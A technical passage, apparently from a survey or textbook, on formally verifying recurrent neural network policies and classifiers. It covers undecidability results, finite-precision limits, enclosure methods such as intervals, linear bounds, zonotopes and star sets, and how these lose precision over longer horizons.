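The original result concerns Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited storage. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) showed that a recurrent network with fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992), they reduced the number of units to about 1,000. They also showed that networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine in time proportional to the machine's own running time.

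A fixed number of units can provide unlimited storage because a single number can have unlimited digits. Suppose the network needs to store a stack of bits, of which it can read, add or remove only the top one. It can write the stack as a number $q$ in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1, with the top bit first. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below it becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Simple arithmetic then does the rest:

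- to read the top bit, compute $4q - 2$ and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1
- to remove the top bit $b$, compute $4q - (2b + 1)$
- to add a bit $b$ on top, compute $q/4 + (2b + 1)/4$

For $q = 0.8125$, the first rule gives 1.25, which clips to 1. Removing that bit leaves 0.25, the code for a stack that contains only the bit 0. Clipping a number $z$ this way equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$, so ReLU networks can do it too. Two such stacks hold the parts of the Turing machine's tape on either side of its current position, and other units store the machine's current state.

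If the unit that signals "the program has finished" triggers an unsafe action, the policy is unsafe if and only if the program eventually finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no verifier can be both sound and complete for all such policies over an unlimited horizon.

This construction has only one history and one memory per step, and each memory is easy to compute from the one before. Yet no algorithm can decide, in general, whether the policy will ever reach a bad memory. A verifier can confirm that any unsafe policy of this kind is unsafe by running it for long enough, but for some safe policies it can never finish a proof.

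The reachable hidden states can be hard to enumerate even when the memory is small. In *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994) treat recurrent networks as piecewise-linear maps applied repeatedly. They prove that such maps can carry out any computation with a state of just two numbers, although a state of one number would require more complicated maps. The plain update with two ReLUs has at most four linear pieces and can express only some of these maps, so a policy with two memory units is not necessarily this hard to analyse.

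A more recent proof, in Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), uses a more natural task for the network than simulating a tape. It starts from a probabilistic automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them at random, with a separate table of transition probabilities for each input symbol. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether some sequence of symbols brings it to an accepting state with probability at least 1/2.

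Bollig builds a ReLU network whose hidden state is the automaton's probability distribution over its states. A plain recurrent network has only one recurrent matrix, but the automaton has one table per symbol, so Bollig copies each state once per symbol and lets the automaton enter each copy only on that copy's symbol. All the tables then fit into one matrix, and the current input selects the matching copies. An automaton with two states and two symbols becomes a network with four hidden units. The network's update is much like the belief update in a POMDP without the final division, so undecidability can arise in a network that does little more than track probabilities. Bollig notes that most other non-trivial verification tasks for recurrent networks are also undecidable.

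### What finite precision changes

The problem is decidable on real computers because they store numbers with a limited number of digits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network whose memory has $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. If the environment is finite too, a verifier could in principle go through all the joint states.

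In practice, finite precision still leaves too many hidden states to enumerate. The largest navigation policy that Marzari and Marchesini tested had twelve memory units. If each is a 32-bit number, there are $2^{384}$ bit patterns, or about $4 \times 10^{115}$. Finite precision also limits the horizon one needs to check, because a run with more steps than there are joint states must visit some joint state twice, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter run with the same ending. But that limit is at least as large as the number of bit patterns.

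Most of these patterns may be unreachable, and finite precision sometimes shrinks the reachable set greatly. Suppose the sensor in the folding network above reports only multiples of 1/1024. Each later step then roughly halves the number of values the memory can have, and from step 12 on the memory is exactly (0, 0) whatever the reading was. If the sensor could report any real number, the memory would range over the same two line segments forever. The digital version is much easier to verify, but a verifier has to analyse that version to discover that its reachable set shrinks. A safety proof for the digital version does not apply to a more precise sensor.

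Other kinds of memory don't avoid the problem. State-space models, a newer type of sequence model, update their memory by a linear rule, $h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + B(x_t)$, and apply nonlinear functions only to the outputs of each layer. Even with this linear rule, Alsmann and Lange (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that it is undecidable in general whether any input sequence makes such a model accept. Their proof uses a three-layer model that checks a written record of another machine's computation. One layer keeps count, the next recalls the previous step, and the last adds up any errors. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

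Alsmann and Lange show that the problem becomes NP-complete when sequence length has a fixed limit. With a fixed number of bits and no length limit, it is PSPACE-complete for models with diagonal matrices $A$ that depend on the input. An algorithm then needs only polynomial storage, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. The problem is this hard even with six bits per number, so storing the memory at low precision does not make it easy. If $A$ is the same at every step, they prove only NP-hardness, a weaker result, so the problem may be easier for such models.

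Transformers look back over the whole input instead of compressing it into a fixed-size memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a simplified type in which each position attends to exactly one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential storage. The problem is this hard because a small transformer can count to enormous numbers, so the shortest input it accepts may be doubly exponentially long in the size of the transformer.

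All these results for state-space models and transformers are worst-case and open-loop. In a particular task, the environment may never produce the sequences that make the problem hard.

### Partial observability is not the cause

Designers give policies memory to cope with partial observability, but partial observability alone does not make a policy hard to verify. Suppose the POMDP is finite and the memory takes only finitely many values, as in a finite-state controller. Once the policy is fixed, the joint states form a finite Markov chain. As Carr and colleagues note, this chain involves no partial observability. The verifier can see the world state because it has the model, even though the agent still cannot.

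Checking such a chain is routine. A verifier can list the reachable joint states with the procedure from the previous section, in time proportional to the number of transitions. It finds the probability of a violation by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per joint state. Spaan's two-state world with one bit of memory has four joint states, and Carr and colleagues report that existing tools can handle chains with billions of states.

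Partial observability makes it hard to find a good policy. For POMDPs, computing a policy that meets a given temporal-logic specification, such as "visit A and then B", is undecidable. Training a recurrent network often finds a good policy, though this is not guaranteed. The resulting policy is also harder to check, because its memory can take an unmanageable number of values.

In a finite POMDP, then, the difficulty comes from the continuous memory. In a continuous environment, verification is hard even for a policy without memory, because the policy can receive infinitely many different observations and checking its network over all of them is already NP-complete. Memory makes verification harder still by adding quantities whose possible values the verifier has to work out, and those values depend on the whole history of the run.

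## Enclosing the hidden states in simple shapes

Because listing every reachable memory rarely works, most verifiers compute a larger set with a simple shape. They begin with a shape $E_0$ that contains the starting memory. At each step they take the previous shape $E_{t-1}$ and the set $X_t$ of permitted inputs, and compute a new shape $E_t$ with

$$E_t \supseteq \{u(h, x) : h \in E_{t-1},\ x \in X_t\}$$

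where $u$ is the memory update, as before. If $E_{t-1}$ contains every memory the network can have after $t-1$ steps, then $E_t$ contains every memory it can have after $t$ steps. Since $E_0$ contains the starting memory, the enclosure is sound at every step. If no memory in the last shape leads to a bad output, the property holds.

The choice of shape determines which relations between the memory's components the verifier can record, and how much each step costs.

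### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which stores a lowest and a highest value for each memory component. Marzari and Marchesini illustrate it with a network that has one memory unit and all weights equal to 1, so that $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$. The inputs are nominally 1 and 2, and each can be off by up to 1. So $x_1$ lies in [0, 2] and $x_2$ in [1, 3]. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the verifier computes:

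- after step 1, $h_1$ is in ReLU(0 + [0, 2]) = [0, 2]
- after step 2, $h_2$ is in ReLU([0, 2] + [1, 3]) = [1, 5]

The output equals $h_2$, and the property requires it to be positive. Its lowest possible value is 1, so the property holds. The second step uses only the interval [0, 2] and does not use $x_1$ again.

With several memory units, some weights may be negative. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the verifier takes the low end of every interval with a positive weight and the high end of every interval with a negative one. It uses the opposite ends to find the highest value, then applies the ReLU to both results. One step takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

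Over a box, this gives the exact range of each new component. But a box does not record which values of different components occur together, and this can make a proof fail. Suppose the corridor agent has seen a left cue, and the lighting shifts both numbers in its reading at step $t$ by the same error $e_t$, between −0.1 and 0.1. After three steps, the intervals are [0.7, 1.3] for h1 and [0, 0.3] for h2. The smallest value of h1 − h2 in this box is 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the agent needs to turn left, so the verifier returns "unknown". But h1 is 0.7 only when all three errors are −0.1, and then h2 is 0. The true smallest difference is 0.7, so the agent always turns left.

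### The triangle around a ReLU

A verifier can keep such relations by describing the memory with linear expressions in the errors. Weighted sums and stable ReLUs keep these expressions linear, so only unstable ReLUs make them nonlinear.

Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges over $[\alpha, \beta]$ with $\alpha < 0 < \beta$. The graph of $y = \max(0, z)$ has a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle, given by

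$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{\beta\,(z - \alpha)}{\beta - \alpha}$$

The last inequality bounds $y$ above by the straight line from $(\alpha, 0)$ to $(\beta, \beta)$. Replacing the graph with the triangle is called the triangle relaxation. The largest overestimate of $y$ occurs at $z = 0$ and equals $-\alpha\beta/(\beta - \alpha)$, which is 0.05 when $\alpha = -0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

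### Linear bounds carried back to the inputs

CROWN, a 2018 method for feed-forward networks, bounds each unit by one line from above and one from below. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended this approach to recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. For a plain recurrent network, their method finds an upper bound on an output as follows:

1. Find a range for the input of every unit at every step, and from it an upper and a lower line for that unit.
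2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last memory's units. Replace each unit by its upper line if its weight is positive and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. The result is a linear expression in the previous memory and the latest input. Replace the units of that memory in the same way, and continue until only inputs remain.
4. Take the largest value of this expression over the permitted inputs. If each input number can be off by up to ε, this is the value at the nominal input plus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

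A lower bound works the same way with the lines exchanged.

In the corridor with lighting errors, the ReLU for h1 is stable, so h1 = 1 + e1 + e2 + e3 exactly. The ReLU for h2 is unstable at all three steps. Its input ranges over [−0.1, 0.1], then [−0.1, 0.2], then [−0.1, 0.3], so the upper lines have slopes 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Substituting them into one another gives

$$h2 \le 0.25\,e1 + 0.5\,e2 + 0.75\,e3 + 0.15$$

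and therefore

$$h1 - h2 \ge 0.85 + 0.75\,e1 + 0.5\,e2 + 0.25\,e3$$

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.7, reached when all three errors are −0.1. This is the true minimum, so this method proves what could not be proved with intervals.

Substitution needs a single lower line, so it cannot use both lower edges of the triangle at once. Any line $y \ge \lambda z$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is sound, and some later methods for feed-forward networks choose $\lambda$ to suit the property being verified.

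Linear bounds take more computation than intervals because step 1 needs its own backward passes. To find the ranges at time step $t$, the verifier goes back through all $t$ time steps. A horizon of 20 therefore requires 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 substitutions, each taking about as much computation as multiplying two matrices the size of $W_h$.

### Zonotopes, polyhedra and star sets

A zonotope describes the memory as a centre plus a list of vectors with adjustable coefficients:

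$$h = c + \sum_i \xi_i\, g_i, \qquad -1 \le \xi_i \le 1$$

Each $\xi_i$ stands for one source of uncertainty. If the same lighting error affects h1 and h2, both components depend on the same $\xi_i$, so the shape preserves the relation between them. Weighted sums are exact, since the verifier computes them by multiplying $c$ and every $g_i$ by the weight matrix. Adding a new, independent input is also exact and lengthens the list of $g_i$. The range of a component is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the $g_i$, so computing it requires no backward pass.

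A zonotope can't represent the triangle, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. It encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram with twice the triangle's area, and adds one new $\xi_i$ per unstable unit. In the corridor this gives a smallest difference of about 0.63, slightly worse than the linear bounds but still enough for a proof. The list of vectors grows at every step, and so does the cost of the next multiplication. (The hybrid zonotopes of Zhang and Xu add yes-or-no variables, which make the shape exact for ReLUs.)

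A polyhedron is the set of memories that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It can express any convex set with flat sides, and intersecting it with another inequality is exact. The update takes the most computation, because the inequalities describe the old memory and rewriting them for the new one generally requires eliminating the old variables. Each time the standard procedure eliminates a variable, it can turn $m$ inequalities into about $m^2/4$. Starting from 20 inequalities, eliminating three variables can produce 100, then 2,500, then over 1.5 million, although many are usually redundant.

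Star sets avoid the elimination by combining the two descriptions:

$$h = c + \sum_i a_i v_i \quad \text{with} \quad P a \le q$$

The inequalities $Pa \le q$ apply to the coefficients $a_i$ rather than to the memory, so a weighted sum changes $c$ and the vectors $v_i$ but leaves $P$ and $q$ alone. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* that a star set can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. Weighted sums, intersections with a half-space and the addition of an independent input are all exact, but finding the exact range of one component requires solving two linear programs, to minimise and maximise it subject to those inequalities.

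Adding a new input is exact only if the input is independent of the memory. In open-loop analysis, the next input can be anything in $X_t$ regardless of the memory, so the verifier can append new coefficients for it. In closed loop, this is still sound if $X_t$ contains every real observation, but it readmits spurious histories, such as a left cue followed by a right cue. To exclude them, the star set would also have to include the world state.

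### Star sets in practice

Tran and colleagues' exact method splits a star set in two at every unstable ReLU, so the number of stars can double each time, as in any method that follows every piece separately. A star's inequalities always refer to the original inputs, so any unsafe star also gives the exact input sequences that lead to the violation.

Their over-approximate method keeps a single star. For each unstable ReLU, it adds one coefficient and the triangle's three inequalities. It keeps both lower edges of the triangle, so in the corridor it also finds the exact value of 0.7. Solving linear programs for every unit is slow, so the user can set a relaxation factor between 0% and 100%. At 0%, the method computes every range by linear programming. At 100%, it uses only quick estimates that ignore the inequalities. In between, it uses linear programs only for the units with the largest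 triangles.

They tested both methods on classifiers that recognise which of 20 speakers is talking, not on policies. The inputs were 25 random vectors of 40 numbers, each repeated unchanged at every step. They checked whether the classification stays the same when every number can be off by up to 0.01 at each step, over horizons of 2 to 20 steps.

On a small network with one recurrent layer, the exact method was about ten times faster at 20 steps than RNSVerify, the unrolling tool by Akintunde and colleagues. The exact method took about 25 seconds per input on average, but the median was 0.18 seconds, and two of the 25 inputs took 87% of the total time. For the slowest input, the number of stars still grew exponentially, by a factor of about 1.6 per step, from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty.

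Tran and colleagues compared the over-approximate method with RnnVerify, a tool by Jacoby and colleagues, which searches for bounds that hold at every step. The six networks had one or two recurrent layers with 2 to 8 memory units each. Tran and colleagues report a speed-up of 100 to 5,000 times, but the results at 20 steps show that this depends heavily on the network. Each table cell gives the number of inputs proved robust out of 25 and the average time in seconds.

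| Memory units per layer | RnnVerify | Stars, no relaxation | Stars, full relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (4.98 s) | 23 (0.08 s) | 23 (0.05 s) |
| 2 and 2 | 25 (8.31 s) | 9 (91.68 s) | 6 (0.28 s) |
| 4 | 12 (150.75 s) | 25 (0.13 s) | 24 (0.05 s) |
| 4 and 2 | 15 (14.07 s) | 18 (14.28 s) | 15 (0.33 s) |
| 4 and 4 | 8 (2.61 s) | 21 (509.02 s) | 12 (0.43 s) |
| 8 | 2 (14.37 s) | 17 (10.60 s) | 9 (0.07 s) |

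For the single layer of four units, stars without relaxation were over 1,000 times faster than RnnVerify, and stars with full relaxation were close to 5,000 times faster at some other horizons. For two layers of four units, stars without relaxation were almost 200 times slower than RnnVerify, although they proved 13 more inputs robust. Full relaxation was always fast, but it missed many of the proofs found without relaxation.

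The RnnVerify column may also include false proofs. On the small network, Jacoby and colleagues reported that all 25 inputs were robust at every horizon from 2 to 20, but the exact star method found violations for 12 of them at 20 steps. Tran and colleagues then raised the permitted error from 0.01 to 1, and RnnVerify still reported all 25 as robust. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, so the RnnVerify results seem more doubtful than the star method's. Speed comparisons with RnnVerify are therefore less informative than they appear.

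### Why gated memories are harder

Everything so far assumed a plain update with ReLUs. An LSTM instead updates its memory cells $c_t$ and its hidden output $h_t$ by

$$c_t = \sigma(f_t)\, c_{t-1} + \sigma(i_t)\tanh(g_t), \qquad h_t = \sigma(o_t)\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and $f_t$, $i_t$, $o_t$ and $g_t$ are weighted sums of the current input and $h_{t-1}$. All products are componentwise. The update multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh twice and a sigmoid by a stored value once. A GRU contains the same kinds of product.

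A sigmoid or tanh on its own depends on one number, and there are formulas for the best lines above and below it. A product depends on two uncertain numbers, so the verifier needs one plane above and one below a curved surface that is neither convex nor concave. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, the surface is shaped like a saddle.

Suppose $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1. Intervals give only $-0.731 \le \sigma(x)\,y \le 0.731$. Since $\sigma(x)$ differs from 0.5 by at most 0.231, there is a better pair of bounds:

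$$0.5\,y - 0.231 \;\le\; \sigma(x)\,y \;\le\; 0.5\,y + 0.231$$

The gap between them is 0.46 instead of 1.46. Like this lower plane, every plane $Ax + (0.5 + A)\,y - 0.231$ with $A$ between −0.19 and 0.19 stays below the surface and leaves the same volume between the plane and the surface. Which plane gives the best final bound depends on the rest of the network.

These planes were easy to find because the ranges are symmetric. According to Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the best planes have no closed-form solution in general. Ko and colleagues use gradient descent to search for each plane's coefficients. Ryou and colleagues object that this is slow and does not guarantee finding the best plane.

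### Finding planes by linear programming

Ryou and colleagues' tool, PROVER, uses the same backward substitution as above, and finds each lower plane $Ax + By + C$ in three stages:

1. It finds the ranges of $x$ and $y$ and draws 100 random points from that rectangle.
2. It solves a linear program for $A$, $B$ and $C$. The plane has to lie below the surface at all the sampled points, and the sum of the vertical gaps at these points should be as small as possible.
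3. The plane might still cut through the surface between the samples. The tool therefore computes the lowest value of surface minus plane over the whole rectangle, and shifts the plane by that amount.

The last stage makes the plane sound. It is quick because the lowest value can occur at only a few points. These are the corners, certain points on the edges and, for $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, certain interior points that solve a fourth-degree equation. For $\sigma(x)\,y$, the edges and corners suffice because a saddle has no lowest point in its interior. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one that leaves the least volume.

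Ryou and colleagues also compute four alternative planes, because the plane with the least volume is not always the best one for the proof. Each alternative comes from sampling only one of the four triangles formed by cutting the rectangle along one diagonal or the other. Any weighted average of sound lower planes is also a sound lower plane, provided the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The tool starts with random weights for every product in the network and computes the resulting lower bound on the property, such as "the correct class scores higher than class 3". It then adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise that bound, and stops as soon as the bound is positive. Since the planes are sound for any such weights, a poor choice can only make the bound less precise.

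Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, change the objective. The volume between the upper and lower planes depends only on the gap at the centre of the rectangle, so they don't need to estimate it from samples. They also add a term for surface area, which favours flatter planes when several leave the same volume. They present solving for both planes together as the main advance, but neither their objective nor their constraints link the two planes, so two separate programs would give the same result. Any gain in precision must therefore come from the new objective. They report proving more cases than earlier tools on image, speech and sentiment classifiers.

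### How far linear bounds have got

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on classifiers of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 pieces and fed the network one piece per step. The networks had 32 to 128 memory units. For each image, POPQORN computed a certified radius, an ε for which it could prove that changing each input number by up to ε never alters the classification. Ko and colleagues also searched for actual changes that altered the classification. The table shows the averages for networks with 32 memory units.

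| Network | Steps | Certified radius | Radius of successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| Plain | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| Plain | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true limit for each image lies between the two radii. Part of the gap may come from the attack, which gave more weight to succeeding than to keeping the change small. But the attack radius barely changes with the number of steps, while the certified radius halves between 4 and 14 steps, probably because the enclosure's errors accumulate. For the LSTMs, 1,000 images took about 4 hours on 16 graphics processors with 4 steps, and a day with 14 steps.

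Ryou and colleagues compared PROVER with POPQORN on an LSTM digit classifier with 32 memory units and 7 steps. They used only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. PROVER certified larger radii at every step. When only the first piece of the image could change, which is the hardest case, the average times per image were:

- 65 seconds for PROVER with fixed planes
- 348 seconds for PROVER with tuned planes
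- 2,160 seconds for POPQORN

In a further test, every piece could change by up to 0.01. With 4 steps and one layer of 32 units, PROVER proved 91% of 100 images robust with tuned planes and 89% with fixed ones. With three such layers, the figures were 95% and 65%, so tuning mattered much more in the deeper network. With 7 steps and one layer, they were 63% and 56%. With tuned planes, going from 4 to 7 steps therefore lowered the share of images proved robust, while tripling the number of layers did not.

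The largest network verified with PROVER recognises human activities from motion sensors and has four LSTM layers of 256 units. PROVER was also tested on two speech classifiers. One recognises spoken digits with two layers of 32 units, over an average of 14.7 steps. The other distinguishes 35 words with two layers of 50 units. The permitted noise was measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. For the 35 words, PROVER proved 75% of recordings robust at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. At −100 dB, each sample can change by up to one 100,000th of the loudest one, which is far less than the background noise in an ordinary room.

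The speech experiments also directly compare intervals with linear bounds. Before the sound reaches the network, a preprocessing stage squares some numbers and takes logarithms of others. When Ryou and colleagues used intervals instead of linear bounds for just these two operations, the share of digit recordings they could prove robust fell from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB.

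### Current tools and policies

Star sets now also cover gated networks. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues present a tool that handles plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs. It reimplements earlier star-set methods, including one from Choi and colleagues' *Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks* (2025). For gated networks it uses sparse star sets, which save memory by dropping redundant vectors and storing only the non-zero entries of the constraint matrix. Users can also have it remove older coefficients, which makes the star's representation smaller but the enclosure looser.

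Tran and colleagues tested this on one LSTM and one GRU that classify handwritten digits, with a horizon of only two steps. Sparse stars proved the most cases when the tool computed ranges by linear programming. The bound-propagation library auto_LiRPA proved as many for small input errors but fewer for larger ones, and POPQORN proved the fewest.

All these experiments concern classifiers, whose outputs don't affect their later inputs. Enclosures have been tested much less on recurrent policies. For comparison, Marzari and Marchesini ran a method based on bounds of this kind on their navigation policies, and it ran out of time at twelve memory units. StarV can follow a controller and a machine together over time, but its closed-loop experiments use a feed-forward controller, and its developers list the behaviour of recurrent networks over time as future work.

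## How the enclosures lose precision

An enclosure proves a policy safe only if every memory it adds to the true set is also safe. In the original corridor, with one cue and an exact sensor, the agent reaches the junction with the memory (1, 0) or (0, 1), and it turns in both cases. So if a verifier returns "unknown" for this policy, it must have added unsafe memories. These can come from several sources, and fixing one may not fix another.

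### Lost relations between units

One property weaker than safety is that the memory holds some cue, meaning h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5. The smallest box around the two true memories, [0, 1] × [0, 1], is too loose to prove even this, because it also contains (0, 0), where the sum is 0. The segment joining the two memories is enough to prove the property, because h1 + h2 = 1 everywhere on it. A zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single vector (0.5, −0.5) is exactly this segment.

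As in the lighting example, the error comes only from combining values that never occur together. The error gets worse with more units. With ten possible cues and one memory unit for each, there would be ten true memories, but the box would have 1,024 corners.

Marzari and Marchesini likewise object that boxes around the memories of trained policies include combinations of unit values that no interaction history produces. *ReachNN* (2019) presents a method for verifying neural controllers and makes a similar criticism of earlier tools, which lost the dependencies between state variables at every control step because they passed on the controller's output as intervals.

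### Gaps that a convex set has to fill

The safety property requires h1 and h2 to differ by at least 0.5. The segment can't be used to prove this, because its midpoint is (0.5, 0.5), where the agent drives into the wall.

No cleverer shape of the same kind would help. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so every convex set that contains both true memories also contains the midpoint. Boxes, zonotopes, polyhedra and star sets are all convex. None of them can prove this policy safe as a single set, however much computation the verifier spends. (The proofs in the previous section avoided the problem because they fixed the cue as "left".)

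A more decisive network would be no easier to verify. If the memories were (10, 0) and (0, 10), the midpoint (5, 5) would still lead to a crash, because unsafe memories lie between the safe ones. The proof therefore depends partly on what the policy does with memories it never has. If the agent stopped when its memory was unclear, instead of driving straight on, the segment would contain no unsafe memory and the proof would succeed.

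Half of the segment and three quarters of the box lead to a crash, while the real agent never crashes. The unsafe share of an enclosure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a policy fails.

### Relaxing one unit at a time

Relaxed activations add error even when the true set is a single point and the verifier keeps every linear relation. Suppose a robot moves an unknown distance $d$ between −1 and 1 along a line, then returns to where it started. It stores its displacement in two units, because a ReLU can't output a negative number:

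$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + x), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - x)$$

The memory starts at (0, 0), and the input $x$ is $d$ at step 1 and $-d$ at step 2. After step 1, one unit holds $|d|$ and the other holds 0, so $a - b = d$. At step 2, the ReLU for $a$ therefore receives $d - d = 0$ for any $d$.

Interval bounds place $a$, $b$ and $-d$ in [0, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 1], so the range for this input is [−2, 2]. The triangle relaxation is tighter because it bounds $a$ and $b$ in terms of $d$, but it still allows $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ when $d = 0$. Its range is [−0.5, 0.5], while the true value is 0.

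Adding the equation $a - b = d$ would remove the whole error. The equation holds for every real run, but the verifier lost it by relaxing each unit separately, because it involves both units. Zhang and Xu report that relaxing all the unstable ReLUs tends to make later sets too large, and attribute this to the "convex-relaxation barrier", a known limit on the precision of such relaxations.

The error also grows with the range of the inputs. If $d$ lies between $-w$ and $w$, the relaxed result can be off by $w/2$, so imprecision from any other source increases this error by widening the range. Longer runs contain more units to relax. In Zhang and Xu's model of two carts joined by springs, the running total of unstable ReLUs rose from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5.

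The last source of added memories is a missing or simplified model of the environment, which admits observation sequences that no real run produces.

### How errors compound

A recurrent network applies its update to its own output, so the verifier encloses a set that already contains the errors of earlier steps. The damage can be large even for a memory with no inputs and no ReLUs. Consider two units whose update rotates the memory by 45 degrees around the origin:

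$$h1' = \frac{h1 - h2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h2' = \frac{h1 + h2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose each unit starts between −1 and 1, so the starting set is a square of half-width 1. After one step it is a diamond whose corners are √2 from the centre, and the smallest box around it has half-width √2. At the next step the true set is the original square again, but the verifier rotates the whole box, including the corners it added, and encloses the result in a new box of half-width 2. The box's half-width grows by a factor of √2 at every step.

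The table also shows a memory that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step while it rotates.

| Steps | True half-width | Box | True half-width, with shrinkage | Box, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 | 2.62 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0.43 | 6.89 |
| 16 | 1 | 256 | 0.19 | 47.4 |

With shrinkage, the initial state's influence on the network gradually fades, but the box keeps growing. Over a full turn, smaller rotations enlarge the box even more. Eight steps of 45 degrees multiply its half-width by 16, while 36 steps of 10 degrees multiply it by about 199. A zonotope would lose no precision here, because the verifier could rotate its vectors exactly.

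*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses the term "wrapping effect" for interval errors that accumulate in closed loop. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) treats the effect as a cause of compounding error in the systems it analyses.

### A recursion for the width of the box

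We can work out the same growth for any plain recurrent network. Let $w_t$ be the vector of interval widths for the memory at step $t$, and let $\delta$ be the vector of interval widths for the inputs. Let $|W|$ be the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

1. Multiplying an interval by a weight $a$ multiplies its width by $|a|$, and adding intervals adds their widths. The weighted sums that enter the activations therefore have widths $|W_h|\,w_{t-1} + |W_x|\,\delta$.
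2. If the activation never decreases and its slope is at most 1, it cannot widen an interval. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet this condition.

Together these give

$$w_t \le |W_h|\, w_{t-1} + |W_x|\, \delta$$

If the starting memory is known exactly, then $w_0 = 0$ and

$$w_t \le \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} |W_h|^k\, |W_x|\, \delta$$

Whether this sum levels off depends on the spectral radius of $|W_h|$. The spectral radius $\rho(M)$ of a matrix $M$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and it gives the long-run growth factor under repeated application of $M$. The widths stay bounded if $\rho(|W_h|)$ is below 1, but the bound can grow exponentially if it is above 1.

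In a linear memory, the true difference between two runs with the same inputs grows or shrinks according to $\rho(W_h)$, which takes the signs of the weights into account. This is never larger than $\rho(|W_h|)$, and the two are equal if no weight is negative. For the shrinking rotation, $\rho(W_h)$ is 0.9 and $\rho(|W_h|)$ is 1.27, so the true difference shrinks while the box grows.

The gap can be much larger with more units. Some 64 × 64 matrices with entries of 1/8 or −1/8 preserve the length of every vector. For such a matrix, $\rho(W_h) = 1$ and $\rho(|W_h|) = 8$. If the box starts with equal widths in all the units, it becomes 32,768 times as wide in five steps, although the true set keeps its size.

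With ReLUs, the box can grow more slowly than the recursion predicts, because they cut off negative values. The folding network from the section on enumeration has $\rho(W_h) = 2$ and $\rho(|W_h|) = 6$. Its first memory unit always stays between 0 and 1, but interval analysis gives upper limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which reach 524,288 at step 20. The limit doubles instead of growing sixfold because the ReLU discards the negative half of the range at every step, but the box is still useless. With tanh, the growth has to stop because no unit can leave the range from −1 to 1, but a box that fills this whole range gives no information about the history either.

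Gates cause a further loss of precision. Suppose an LSTM's stored value lies in [1, 2] and its forget gate in [0.8, 0.9]. Any fixed gate value in this range would shrink the stored interval's width from 1 to at most 0.9, but interval multiplication gives [0.8, 1.8], which still has width 1.

### Measured losses over longer horizons

Published measurements also show precision falling with the horizon, though much less sharply than in the rotation example. The previous section gave Ko and colleagues' results for plain networks with 32 memory units. Their results for 64 units, below, add a third quantity, an estimate of the smallest harmful change based on how steeply the output varies near the input. Unlike the certified radius, this estimate comes with no guarantee.

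| Steps | Certified radius | Estimated limit | Radius of successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0219 | 0.1099 | 0.2957 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.1013 | 0.2660 |
| 14 | 0.0087 | 0.1259 | 0.3267 |

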